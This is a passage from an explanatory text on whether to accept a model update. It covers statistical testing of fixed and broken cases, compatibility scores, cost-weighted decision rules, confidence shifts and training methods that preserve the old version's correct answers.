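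To plan a test, we can estimate how much groups inflate the variance with the factor $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of cases per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of cases in the same group. If the 1,000 emails came from 100 senders with ten emails each and $\rho$ were 0.2, the factor would be 2.8. The interval for the spam filter's gain would widen from [0.6, 5.4] to [−1.0, 7.0] points, and the gain would no longer be significant.

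The correction is unreliable when there are few groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a larger collection. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all came from ten templates. Resampling whole templates, a common correction, gave 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates. On programming tasks from two software projects, the intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Estimating the correlation from earlier results and widening the intervals accordingly raised these rates to between 93% and 98%.

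A simpler safeguard is to count groups as well as cases. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) applies McNemar's test to 500 pairs of runs per model, five for each of 100 tasks. Since the five pairs for each task are not independent, the paper also reports how many tasks gained and how many lost. Grouping also weakens the bound from the rule of three. If 300 emails come from 30 senders and an update breaks either all of a sender's emails or none, finding no broken emails shows only that the broken rate is below about 10%.

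Analysts can also use a *mixed model*, which estimates several sources of variation at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a mixed model reproduces Miller's paired and clustered estimates for two language models and extends them to three or more. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, also argues for explicit statistical models, partly because they can estimate each question's difficulty.

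### Subgroups and repeated tests

An overall gain can hide a loss for one group of users, so customers should also test important subgroups separately. These tests have little power. The exact test can't be significant at the 5% level with fewer than six fixed or broken cases, and with exactly six, all must be in the same direction. If an update breaks 6 of 100 payroll emails and fixes 1, $p$ is 12.5%, so the test doesn't establish a net loss. But the upper bound on the broken rate is 11.5%, so the result doesn't show that the update is safe for payroll emails either.

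Testing many subgroups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If an update has no net effect on any of 20 subgroups, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests is significant at the 5% level can be as high as 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, in this case from 5% to 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. A subgroup then needs at least ten changed cases, all fixed or all broken, to show a significant effect, instead of six.

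*Holm's method* gives the same protection but detects more real differences. It compares the smallest $p$ with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first $p$ above its threshold. *XREPOTEST* (2026) used it on 90 comparisons between programming models. If there were no real differences, we would expect four or five $p$-values below 5% by chance, but 56 comparisons were significant after the correction.

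Upper bounds need a similar adjustment if they are all to hold at once. With 20 subgroups, each bound needs 99.75% confidence, and the rule of three becomes a rule of six. If none of 300 cases broke, the upper bound on the broken rate is then about 2%. But a customer who accepts an update only if every subgroup passes can keep the ordinary 95% bounds. If any subgroup's true rate is above the limit, that subgroup has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the update has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

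Running several tests can also weaken a finding. Kübler and colleagues calculate three $p$-values for each model: one for all questions pooled, one for the task with the clearest drop, and one that combines the results of the separate tasks. They flag a loss if any of the three is below 5%, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. For one flagged loss, about 0.3 points overall, the lowest $p$-value was 2.5%, which would not pass the 1.7% threshold of a Bonferroni correction for three tests.

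McNemar's test also assumes that someone chose the two versions before looking at the results. If a team tries ten candidates and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is probably luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, simulated teams that chose an update and judged it on the same data, accepting any gain above zero. Depending on the collection of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on new data. Among accepted updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, the share was between 38% and 64%. A customer who has compared several candidates should therefore retest the chosen one on cases not used to choose it.

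## Deciding whether to accept an update

A customer who has measured the broken rate still has to decide how high a rate to tolerate. The spam filter's update leaves 170 mistakes in every 1,000 emails instead of 200, but 60 of the 170 are new. People disagree about whether a new mistake is worse than an old one.

If it isn't, the version with the higher net accuracy is the better choice. A patient whose illness the new version misses is no worse off than one whose illness the old version would have missed. Rejecting the update keeps 60 emails correctly labeled but leaves 90 others mislabeled. It also shouldn't matter which version came first. If the 83% version were already running, nobody would propose replacing it with the 80% version, even though the switch would fix 60 emails.

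The argument against deciding by net accuracy is that people and software have adapted to the old version, so a new mistake is more likely than an old one to go unnoticed. According to Yan and colleagues, companies seldom update trained models, despite the steady improvements that researchers publish, because an update could break later processing steps. However, delaying an update also leaves the old mistakes in place.

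### An experiment with human–AI teams

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of adaptation with paid online workers. Each worker played a game with an AI called Marvin, which labelled 150 objects, one at a time, as "defective" or "not defective". The worker could accept Marvin's label or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

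Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted every label would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Because the correct labels were random, workers couldn't learn to do the task themselves. They could only learn when to distrust Marvin, whose mistakes followed a visible pattern, such as mislabeling every object that was both blue and square.

After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which added no new mistakes. For example, Marvin might now fail only on objects that were small, blue and square. Others got an incompatible update, which was equally accurate but made mistakes on objects that Marvin used to label correctly. Compared with teams that got no update, teams with the compatible update did better, while teams with the incompatible update did worse despite having a more accurate AI, because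 the workers had to learn a new pattern of mistakes.

The payments show when each side of the dispute is right. The table gives the change in a worker's earnings when an update fixes or breaks the prediction for one object.

| Worker | Fixed object | Broken object |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | +20 cents | −20 cents |
| Knows the old pattern of mistakes but not the new one | 0 | −20 cents |
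| Has learned the new pattern | +4 cents | −4 cents |

Net accuracy determines whether an update helps workers who accept everything, because a fix gains them as much as a break loses. It also determines whether the update helps workers who have learned the new pattern. But workers who still rely on the old pattern gain nothing from a fixed object, because they keep choosing "compute" for it. A broken object costs them 20 cents, because they lose 16 cents instead of earning the 4 they expect.

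How much this matters depends on how long the adjustment takes. Suppose an update fixes 10% of the objects and breaks 5%. A worker who relies on the old pattern loses an average of 1 cent per object, and a worker who has learned the new one gains 0.2 cents. If learning takes 20 objects, the worker loses 20 cents and needs another 100 objects to earn them back. The game ended 75 objects after the update, which favoured keeping the old version. Someone who will use the new version for years has time to recover from a longer adjustment, unless the next update arrives first.

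The game also gave workers a simple pattern to learn. Many real mistakes come from near-ties and have no pattern that a user could notice. Users who never learned where the old version fails have nothing to relearn, so net accuracy is a reasonable guide for them. But software can depend on the old version's output, and it doesn't adjust by itself. For example, a list of fake company names written to match one character reader's output stays wrong after an update until someone rewrites it.

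### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues also introduced the *compatibility score*, $1 - b/a$, which Srivastava and colleagues later called backward trust compatibility. It is the share of the old version's right answers that remain right after the update. For the spam filter, this is 740 / 800, or 92.5%.

Bansal and colleagues measured how compatible ordinary retraining is by training classifiers on 200 examples, retraining them on 5,000, and averaging the results over 500 runs. They used two kinds of classifier to predict repeat offences, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The average compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

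The lowest score came from a simple model that predicted hospital deaths. After retraining, it got 60% of its previously right answers wrong, although its score for ranking patients by risk rose from 0.68 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better ranking doesn't guarantee better accuracy. With two labels, an update that breaks 60% of the old right answers must lower accuracy if the old accuracy was above 62.5%. The update may therefore have made the labels less accurate overall, rather than more accurate at the expense of some previously right answers.

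The score counts every broken case, but Bansal and colleagues also define a weaker standard for individual users. An update is *locally compatible* with a user if it breaks no case on which that user trusts the model. If people would check the spam filter's decision on 20 of the 60 emails where the update breaks it, only the other 40 would mislead anyone. A provider with millions of customers can't track when each of them trusts the model, but a company can find out which cases its own staff check.

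### A decision rule

A customer can settle the dispute for a particular application by putting a price on each kind of change. If $v$ is the value of a fixed case and $c$ is the cost of a broken one, an update with $F$ fixed and $B$ broken cases is worth

$$V = F\cdot v - B\cdot c.$$

For the spam filter, $V = 90v - 60c$. If a break costs exactly what a fix is worth, the update gains the equivalent of 30 fixes. If a break costs twice as much, it loses the equivalent of 30. The value is zero when $c$ is 1.5 times $v$, so the update loses once a break costs more than that. In general, the highest acceptable cost ratio is $F/B$:

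| Update from 80% to 83% | Fixed | Broken | Highest acceptable cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new mistakes | 30 | 0 | no limit |
| The spam example | 90 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Independent errors | 166 | 136 | 1.2 |
| As many new mistakes as possible | 200 | 170 | 1.2 |

Real updates fall in a similar range. In Xu and Wu's single runs, the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 fixed 42 answers and broke 19 on instruction following, a ratio of 2.2. On graduate-level knowledge it fixed 27 and broke 20, a ratio of 1.4. A customer who gives a break twice the weight of a fix would accept the update for the first task and refuse it for the second.

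With 90 fixed and 60 broken cases, the ratio of fixed to broken is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.1. A customer who weighs each broken case 1.4 times as heavily as each fixed one therefore can't be sure that the update is worthwhile, even though 1.5 is above 1.4.

The costs may also change over time. Suppose the filter handles 1,000 emails a day, a fix is worth 10 cents, and a break costs 20 cents for the first 30 days and 10 cents once people have adjusted. The update loses $3 a day for 30 days, then gains $3 a day, so it breaks even after 60 days. Any one-off cost, such as rewriting rules or retesting software, delays the break-even date. A customer whose software responds differently to different wrong answers should also subtract a cost for errors where the update replaces one wrong answer with another.

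Some mistakes are too serious for any number of fixes elsewhere to make up for them. A hospital might refuse any update that breaks more than a set share of emergency cases, however many routine cases it fixes. It then needs an upper bound on the broken rate for emergency cases, because under the rule above, enough small gains could outweigh a large loss.

### Where the broken cases fall

A single price for all broken cases assumes that they are equally serious. In spam filtering, they usually aren't. A spam email in the inbox is a nuisance, but a harmless email in the spam folder may be an unpaid invoice or a job offer. Suppose the update's changes divide up as follows, and that losing a harmless email is five times as bad as receiving a spam email:

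| Correct label | Fixed | Broken | Cost of one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| Not spam | 10 | 40 | 5 |

The update prevents 80 × 1 + 10 × 5 = 130 units of harm and causes 20 × 1 + 40 × 5 = 220, so it does more harm than good even if nobody has adapted to the old version. People who think new and old mistakes are equally bad should therefore still refuse it. The update raises accuracy only because accuracy gives a lost invoice and an unwanted advertisement the same weight.

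The cases an update breaks can also come mostly from one group of people. Bansal and colleagues describe a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions about whether elderly patients will return to hospital. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its remaining mistakes are on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make the wrong decision for some of them.

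Chen and colleagues show that a service's accuracy can rise while its *group disparity* grows. Group disparity is the accuracy for the group that a service handles best minus the accuracy for the group it handles worst. DIGIT contains digits spoken by people with American, French and German accents. In 2020, Google's speech service had the lowest accuracy of the three services on DIGIT and the smallest disparity. Its accuracy later rose by more than 20 points, but the gap between accents also widened. On a large collection of photos, Microsoft's image service gained about 10 points, and the gap between photos of men and women widened.

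An update can widen the accuracy gap between two groups while improving accuracy for both. If accuracy rises from 30% to 60% for one group and from 30% to 50% for the other, the gap grows from 0 to 10 points. A gap can also shrink because the group with higher accuracy got worse. A change in the gap therefore doesn't show whether the update broke anything, and customers should count fixed and broken cases within each group as well as comparing the groups' accuracies. Groups can overlap with classes, so a customer may have to look at combinations, such as harmless emails in one language.

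### Changes in confidence

Customers who rely on confidence scores also have to check how an update changes those. Chen and colleagues measure *confidence movement*, the average change in the score on inputs that keep the same prediction:

$$CM = \frac{\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{old}}(x)=f_{\text{new}}(x)\}\cdot[q_{\text{new}}(x)-q_{\text{old}}(x)]}{\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{old}}(x)=f_{\text{new}}(x)\}}.$$

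Here $q$ is the confidence score, and a positive result means that the service became more confident. (The formula in the HAPI paper subtracts in the opposite order, but the paper's account of the speech services treats an increase as positive, as here.)

A rise in confidence is not evidence that a service has improved. On DIGIT, the confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose by 31.7 points between 2020 and 2021, while its accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. The confidence of IBM's service fell slightly as its accuracy rose.

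A rise of 31.7 points is large enough to make any existing threshold for human review unreliable. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the old scores on these recordings averaged at most 68.3%, which means at least 24% of them were below 90%. A customer who sent every prediction scoring below 90% to a person would have had at least that share reviewed. After the update, a prediction that used to score 65% might score 97% and skip review even if it is wrong.

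Here is an invented example with 1,000 recordings and a threshold of 90%. Reviewers correct every mistake they check.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Total mistakes by the service | 170 | 190 |
| Predictions accepted automatically | 700 | 950 |
| Mistakes among them | 20 | 160 |
| Predictions sent to a reviewer | 300 | 50 |

The service makes only 20 more mistakes, but 140 more mistakes get past the reviewers. The reviewers' lower workload might look like a benefit. To keep the additional mistakes from getting through, the customer can use labelled cases to find a new threshold at which automatically accepted predictions are as accurate as before. The new version may then send more predictions to reviewers than the old one, and this extra work is a drawback of the update. If no threshold restores the old accuracy, the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones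 well enough to decide which predictions to accept automatically.

An update can raise confidence on some inputs and lower it on others. Microsoft's service became more confident on three of the four speech datasets and slightly less confident on the fourth. Amazon's sentiment service became more confident on reviews in one language and less confident on those in the other. (According to the main text, confidence rose on English and fell on Chinese, but a figure caption and the tabulated values indicate the reverse.) A company with customers in both languages would have needed a separate confidence threshold for each language.

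### What a provider should report

A customer needs far more than the two accuracies to apply the decision rule. A useful announcement would contain the following:

| Information | What a customer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact names and dates of both versions, and the settings used | repeat the test |
| Source and number of test cases | judge whether they resemble the customer's own |
| Both accuracies on the same cases | calculate the net gain |
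| Numbers of fixed cases, broken cases and changed errors | apply the decision rule |
| Share of answers that change when each version runs twice | subtract ordinary variation |
| An interval for the net gain and an upper bound on the broken rate | allow for chance |
| The same counts by class, group and severity | find concentrated losses |
| Change in confidence scores | reset thresholds |
| Predictions on individual cases, where the data can be public | check all of the above |
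| Retirement date of the old version | plan the switch |

Customers can use these counts to calculate both compatibility scores that Srivastava and colleagues recommend. The counts are also safer to publish than a single "negative flip rate", because readers can divide them by whichever total suits their purpose.

OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its new moderation model gives some of the information needed to decide whether to accept the update. It reports improvement in 98% of the 40 languages tested, so one language probably did not improve. It doesn't report how many texts in each language the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong.

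A shorter notice can still be useful. Customers could work out which tests to repeat from OpenAI's September 2026 notice about the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but they had to count the fixed and broken cases themselves.

### Training a new version to keep old right answers

Providers can also reduce the number of broken cases before they release an update. The aim is to copy the old model only where it is right, since copying it everywhere would break nothing but leave all its errors in place, as Yan and colleagues point out.

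A simple way to do this is to give extra weight in training to examples that the old version gets right, so that mistakes on them count more. Bansal and colleagues proposed this in 2019, and Yan and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, *focal distillation*. In distillation, a model learns from another model's scores for every label as well as from the correct labels. Focal distillation makes the new version imitate the old version's scores on all examples, but more strongly where the old version is right. It adds this penalty to the ordinary training objective:

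$$\sum_i\left[\alpha+\beta\cdot\mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i\}\right]\cdot d\big(z_{\text{new}}(x_i),z_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big).$$

Here $z$ stands for a model's scores and $d$ for the distance between the two sets of scores. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, an example that the old version gets right counts six times as much as one it gets wrong.

When the researchers trained ResNet-18 a second time, this method cut the broken rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate barely changed, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Imitating the old version equally on all examples reduced the broken rate only to 3.90%, and imitating it just where it was right reduced the rate only to 5.25%. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples. When they put too much emphasis on the examples the old model got right, with $\beta = 20$, the broken rate rose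 to 6.94% and the error rate to 33.55%.

Retraining the same network doesn't improve accuracy, so that experiment couldn't show how much of an accuracy gain the method loses. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 is more informative. The fixed shares and ratios in this table can be calculated from the published error and broken rates.

| Training method | New error | Fixed | Broken | Fixed cases per broken case |
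|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.85% | 9.28% | 4.89% | 1.9 |
| Extra weight on old right answers | 24.41% | 9.61% | 3.78% | 2.5 |
| Focal distillation | 26.32% | 6.82% | 2.90% | 2.4 |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 22.20% | 5.51% | 1.64% | 3.4 |

Compared with ordinary training, focal distillation prevents breaks on 2.0% of the images but loses fixes on 2.5%. By the decision rule, it is worth using only if a break does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a fix does good.

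In this experiment, giving extra weight to examples the old model got right worked better than focal distillation. It fixed more cases, and it remains the better update until a break counts about 3.2 times as much as a fix. At that ratio, keeping ResNet-18 would be better than either update. But the extra weight isn't reliable. On photos of plants and animals, it raised the broken rate from 7.77% to 11.07% and the error rate by more than 4 points, while focal distillation cut the broken rate to 2.71% and raised the error rate by less than a point.

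Ensembles, which average the scores of several networks, had the lowest broken rates, at 1.70% when both the old and new groups were ResNet-18 networks and 1.64% when the new group was ResNet-50. These rates aren't directly comparable with the others because the old version was also an ensemble and already more accurate than a single network. A provider would have to run 16 networks for every prediction, with about 16 times as many weights as a single network. Yan and colleagues consider this impractical for large services and treat the result as a target for methods that need less computation.

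Focal distillation reduces accuracy more when the old version is much weaker than the new one, because the new version also learns some of the old one's mistakes by imitating it. When the researchers both enlarged the network and doubled its training data, ordinary training lowered the error rate to 23.81% and broke 3.56% of the cases. Focal distillation broke 2.44%, but its error rate was 27.90%, about 4 points higher.

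### Protecting old labels when adding new ones

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for updates that add labels, which turn especially many correct predictions into errors. The method adds a fixed bonus to the score of every new label during training. This makes the new labels easier to recognise, but the model has to learn to distinguish the old labels more clearly for their scores to exceed the raised scores of the new ones. Removing the bonus after training leaves the old labels with larger margins.

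The bonus alone would leave the model weak on the new labels, so Ricci and colleagues also train it to imitate both the old version and a separate model trained on all the labels in the ordinary way. The provider has to train that extra model and find a suitable size for the bonus by trial and error.

They tested the method on ImageNet, with an old ResNet-18 trained on 500 labels and a new one trained on 1,000. On images from the original 500 labels, the broken rate was 9.15% with ordinary training and 6.09% with the method. The error rate over all 1,000 labels hardly changed, from 32.88% to 32.76%.

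The average error rate stayed nearly constant because a gain on the old labels offset a loss on the new ones. The error rate on the old labels fell from 28.40% to 24.68%. Since each half of the labels has the same number of test images, the error rate on the new labels must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. Customers who need only the old labels would prefer this version, while those who wanted the new labels would prefer ordinary training. This conflict almost disappeared when the new network was the larger ResNet-50. The broken rate fell from 6.14% to 3.79%, and the error rate on the new labels rose by only about 0.2 points.

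### A compatibility adapter for language models

Developers often specialise a language model for one task by training an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When the underlying model changes, they have to train the adapter again. MUSCLE, by Echterhoff and colleagues, adds another round of training to make the new adapter compatible with the old version. Where the adapter predicts the correct next piece of text, it learns to match the new version's probabilities. Otherwise, it learns to match the old version's. After training, only one model has to run.

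The best result came from an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, tested on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the right continuation of a text. The broken rate fell from 10.3% to 6.1%, a reduction of about 40%, and accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%. Higher accuracy explains part of the reduction, because a model that makes fewer mistakes tends to break fewer cases. If the broken rate had fallen only in proportion to the new version's errors, it would have been about 7.8%. So roughly 60% of the reduction reflects better accuracy, and the rest closer agreement with the old version's right answers.

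MUSCLE helped little when the two versions differed widely in ability. The small model Phi 1 solved 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, and its successor solved 30.0%. The method lowered the successor's score to 27.0% and left the broken rate at 2.0%. As with focal distillation, imitating a much weaker model isn't worthwhile. Echterhoff and colleagues didn't test updates that change how the model divides text into pieces, such as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

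### Sending some requests to the old version

Customers of a commercial service usually can't retrain its model, but they may be able to keep using the old version for some requests while the provider still offers it. Choosing those requests is difficult because going back to the old version can also bring back errors that the update fixed.

Sheng and Lu ranked requests by the risk that the update had broken their answers and sent the riskiest 10% to the old version. They estimated this risk by comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text. They reported three cases. The numbers of repaired and lost answers below are approximations calculated from their percentages.

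| Update | Test | Broken answers repaired | Fixed answers lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | school mathematics | 12 of 45 | 16 | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | code (MBPP) | 8 of 26 | 8 | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | code (HumanEval) | 5 of 17 | 2 | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma update showed a clear net gain, and it came from about three programming problems. The mathematics result could still be worthwhile for a customer who has adapted to the old version. It repaired 12 broken answers but lost 16 fixed ones, which is a net benefit if a break does more than 1.3 times as much harm as a fix does good.

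Choosing the risk measure is also difficult. On the mathematics test, the new version's own low confidence would have caught 40% of the broken answers, compared with 27% for the measure based on both versions. On HumanEval, low confidence caught none. Sheng and Lu chose the measures after they had the results, so a customer would need a separate set of labelled cases to choose one. Comparing the two versions' probabilities also requires running both on each request and access to details that many commercial services don't provide.

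A rule based on the kind of request is simpler. If most of the serious broken cases are payroll emails, the customer can keep the old filter for payroll emails and use the new one for everything else. The customer should test that rule on fresh emails, since payroll emails may have made up most of those cases by chance. The customer should also find another solution before the provider retires the old version.
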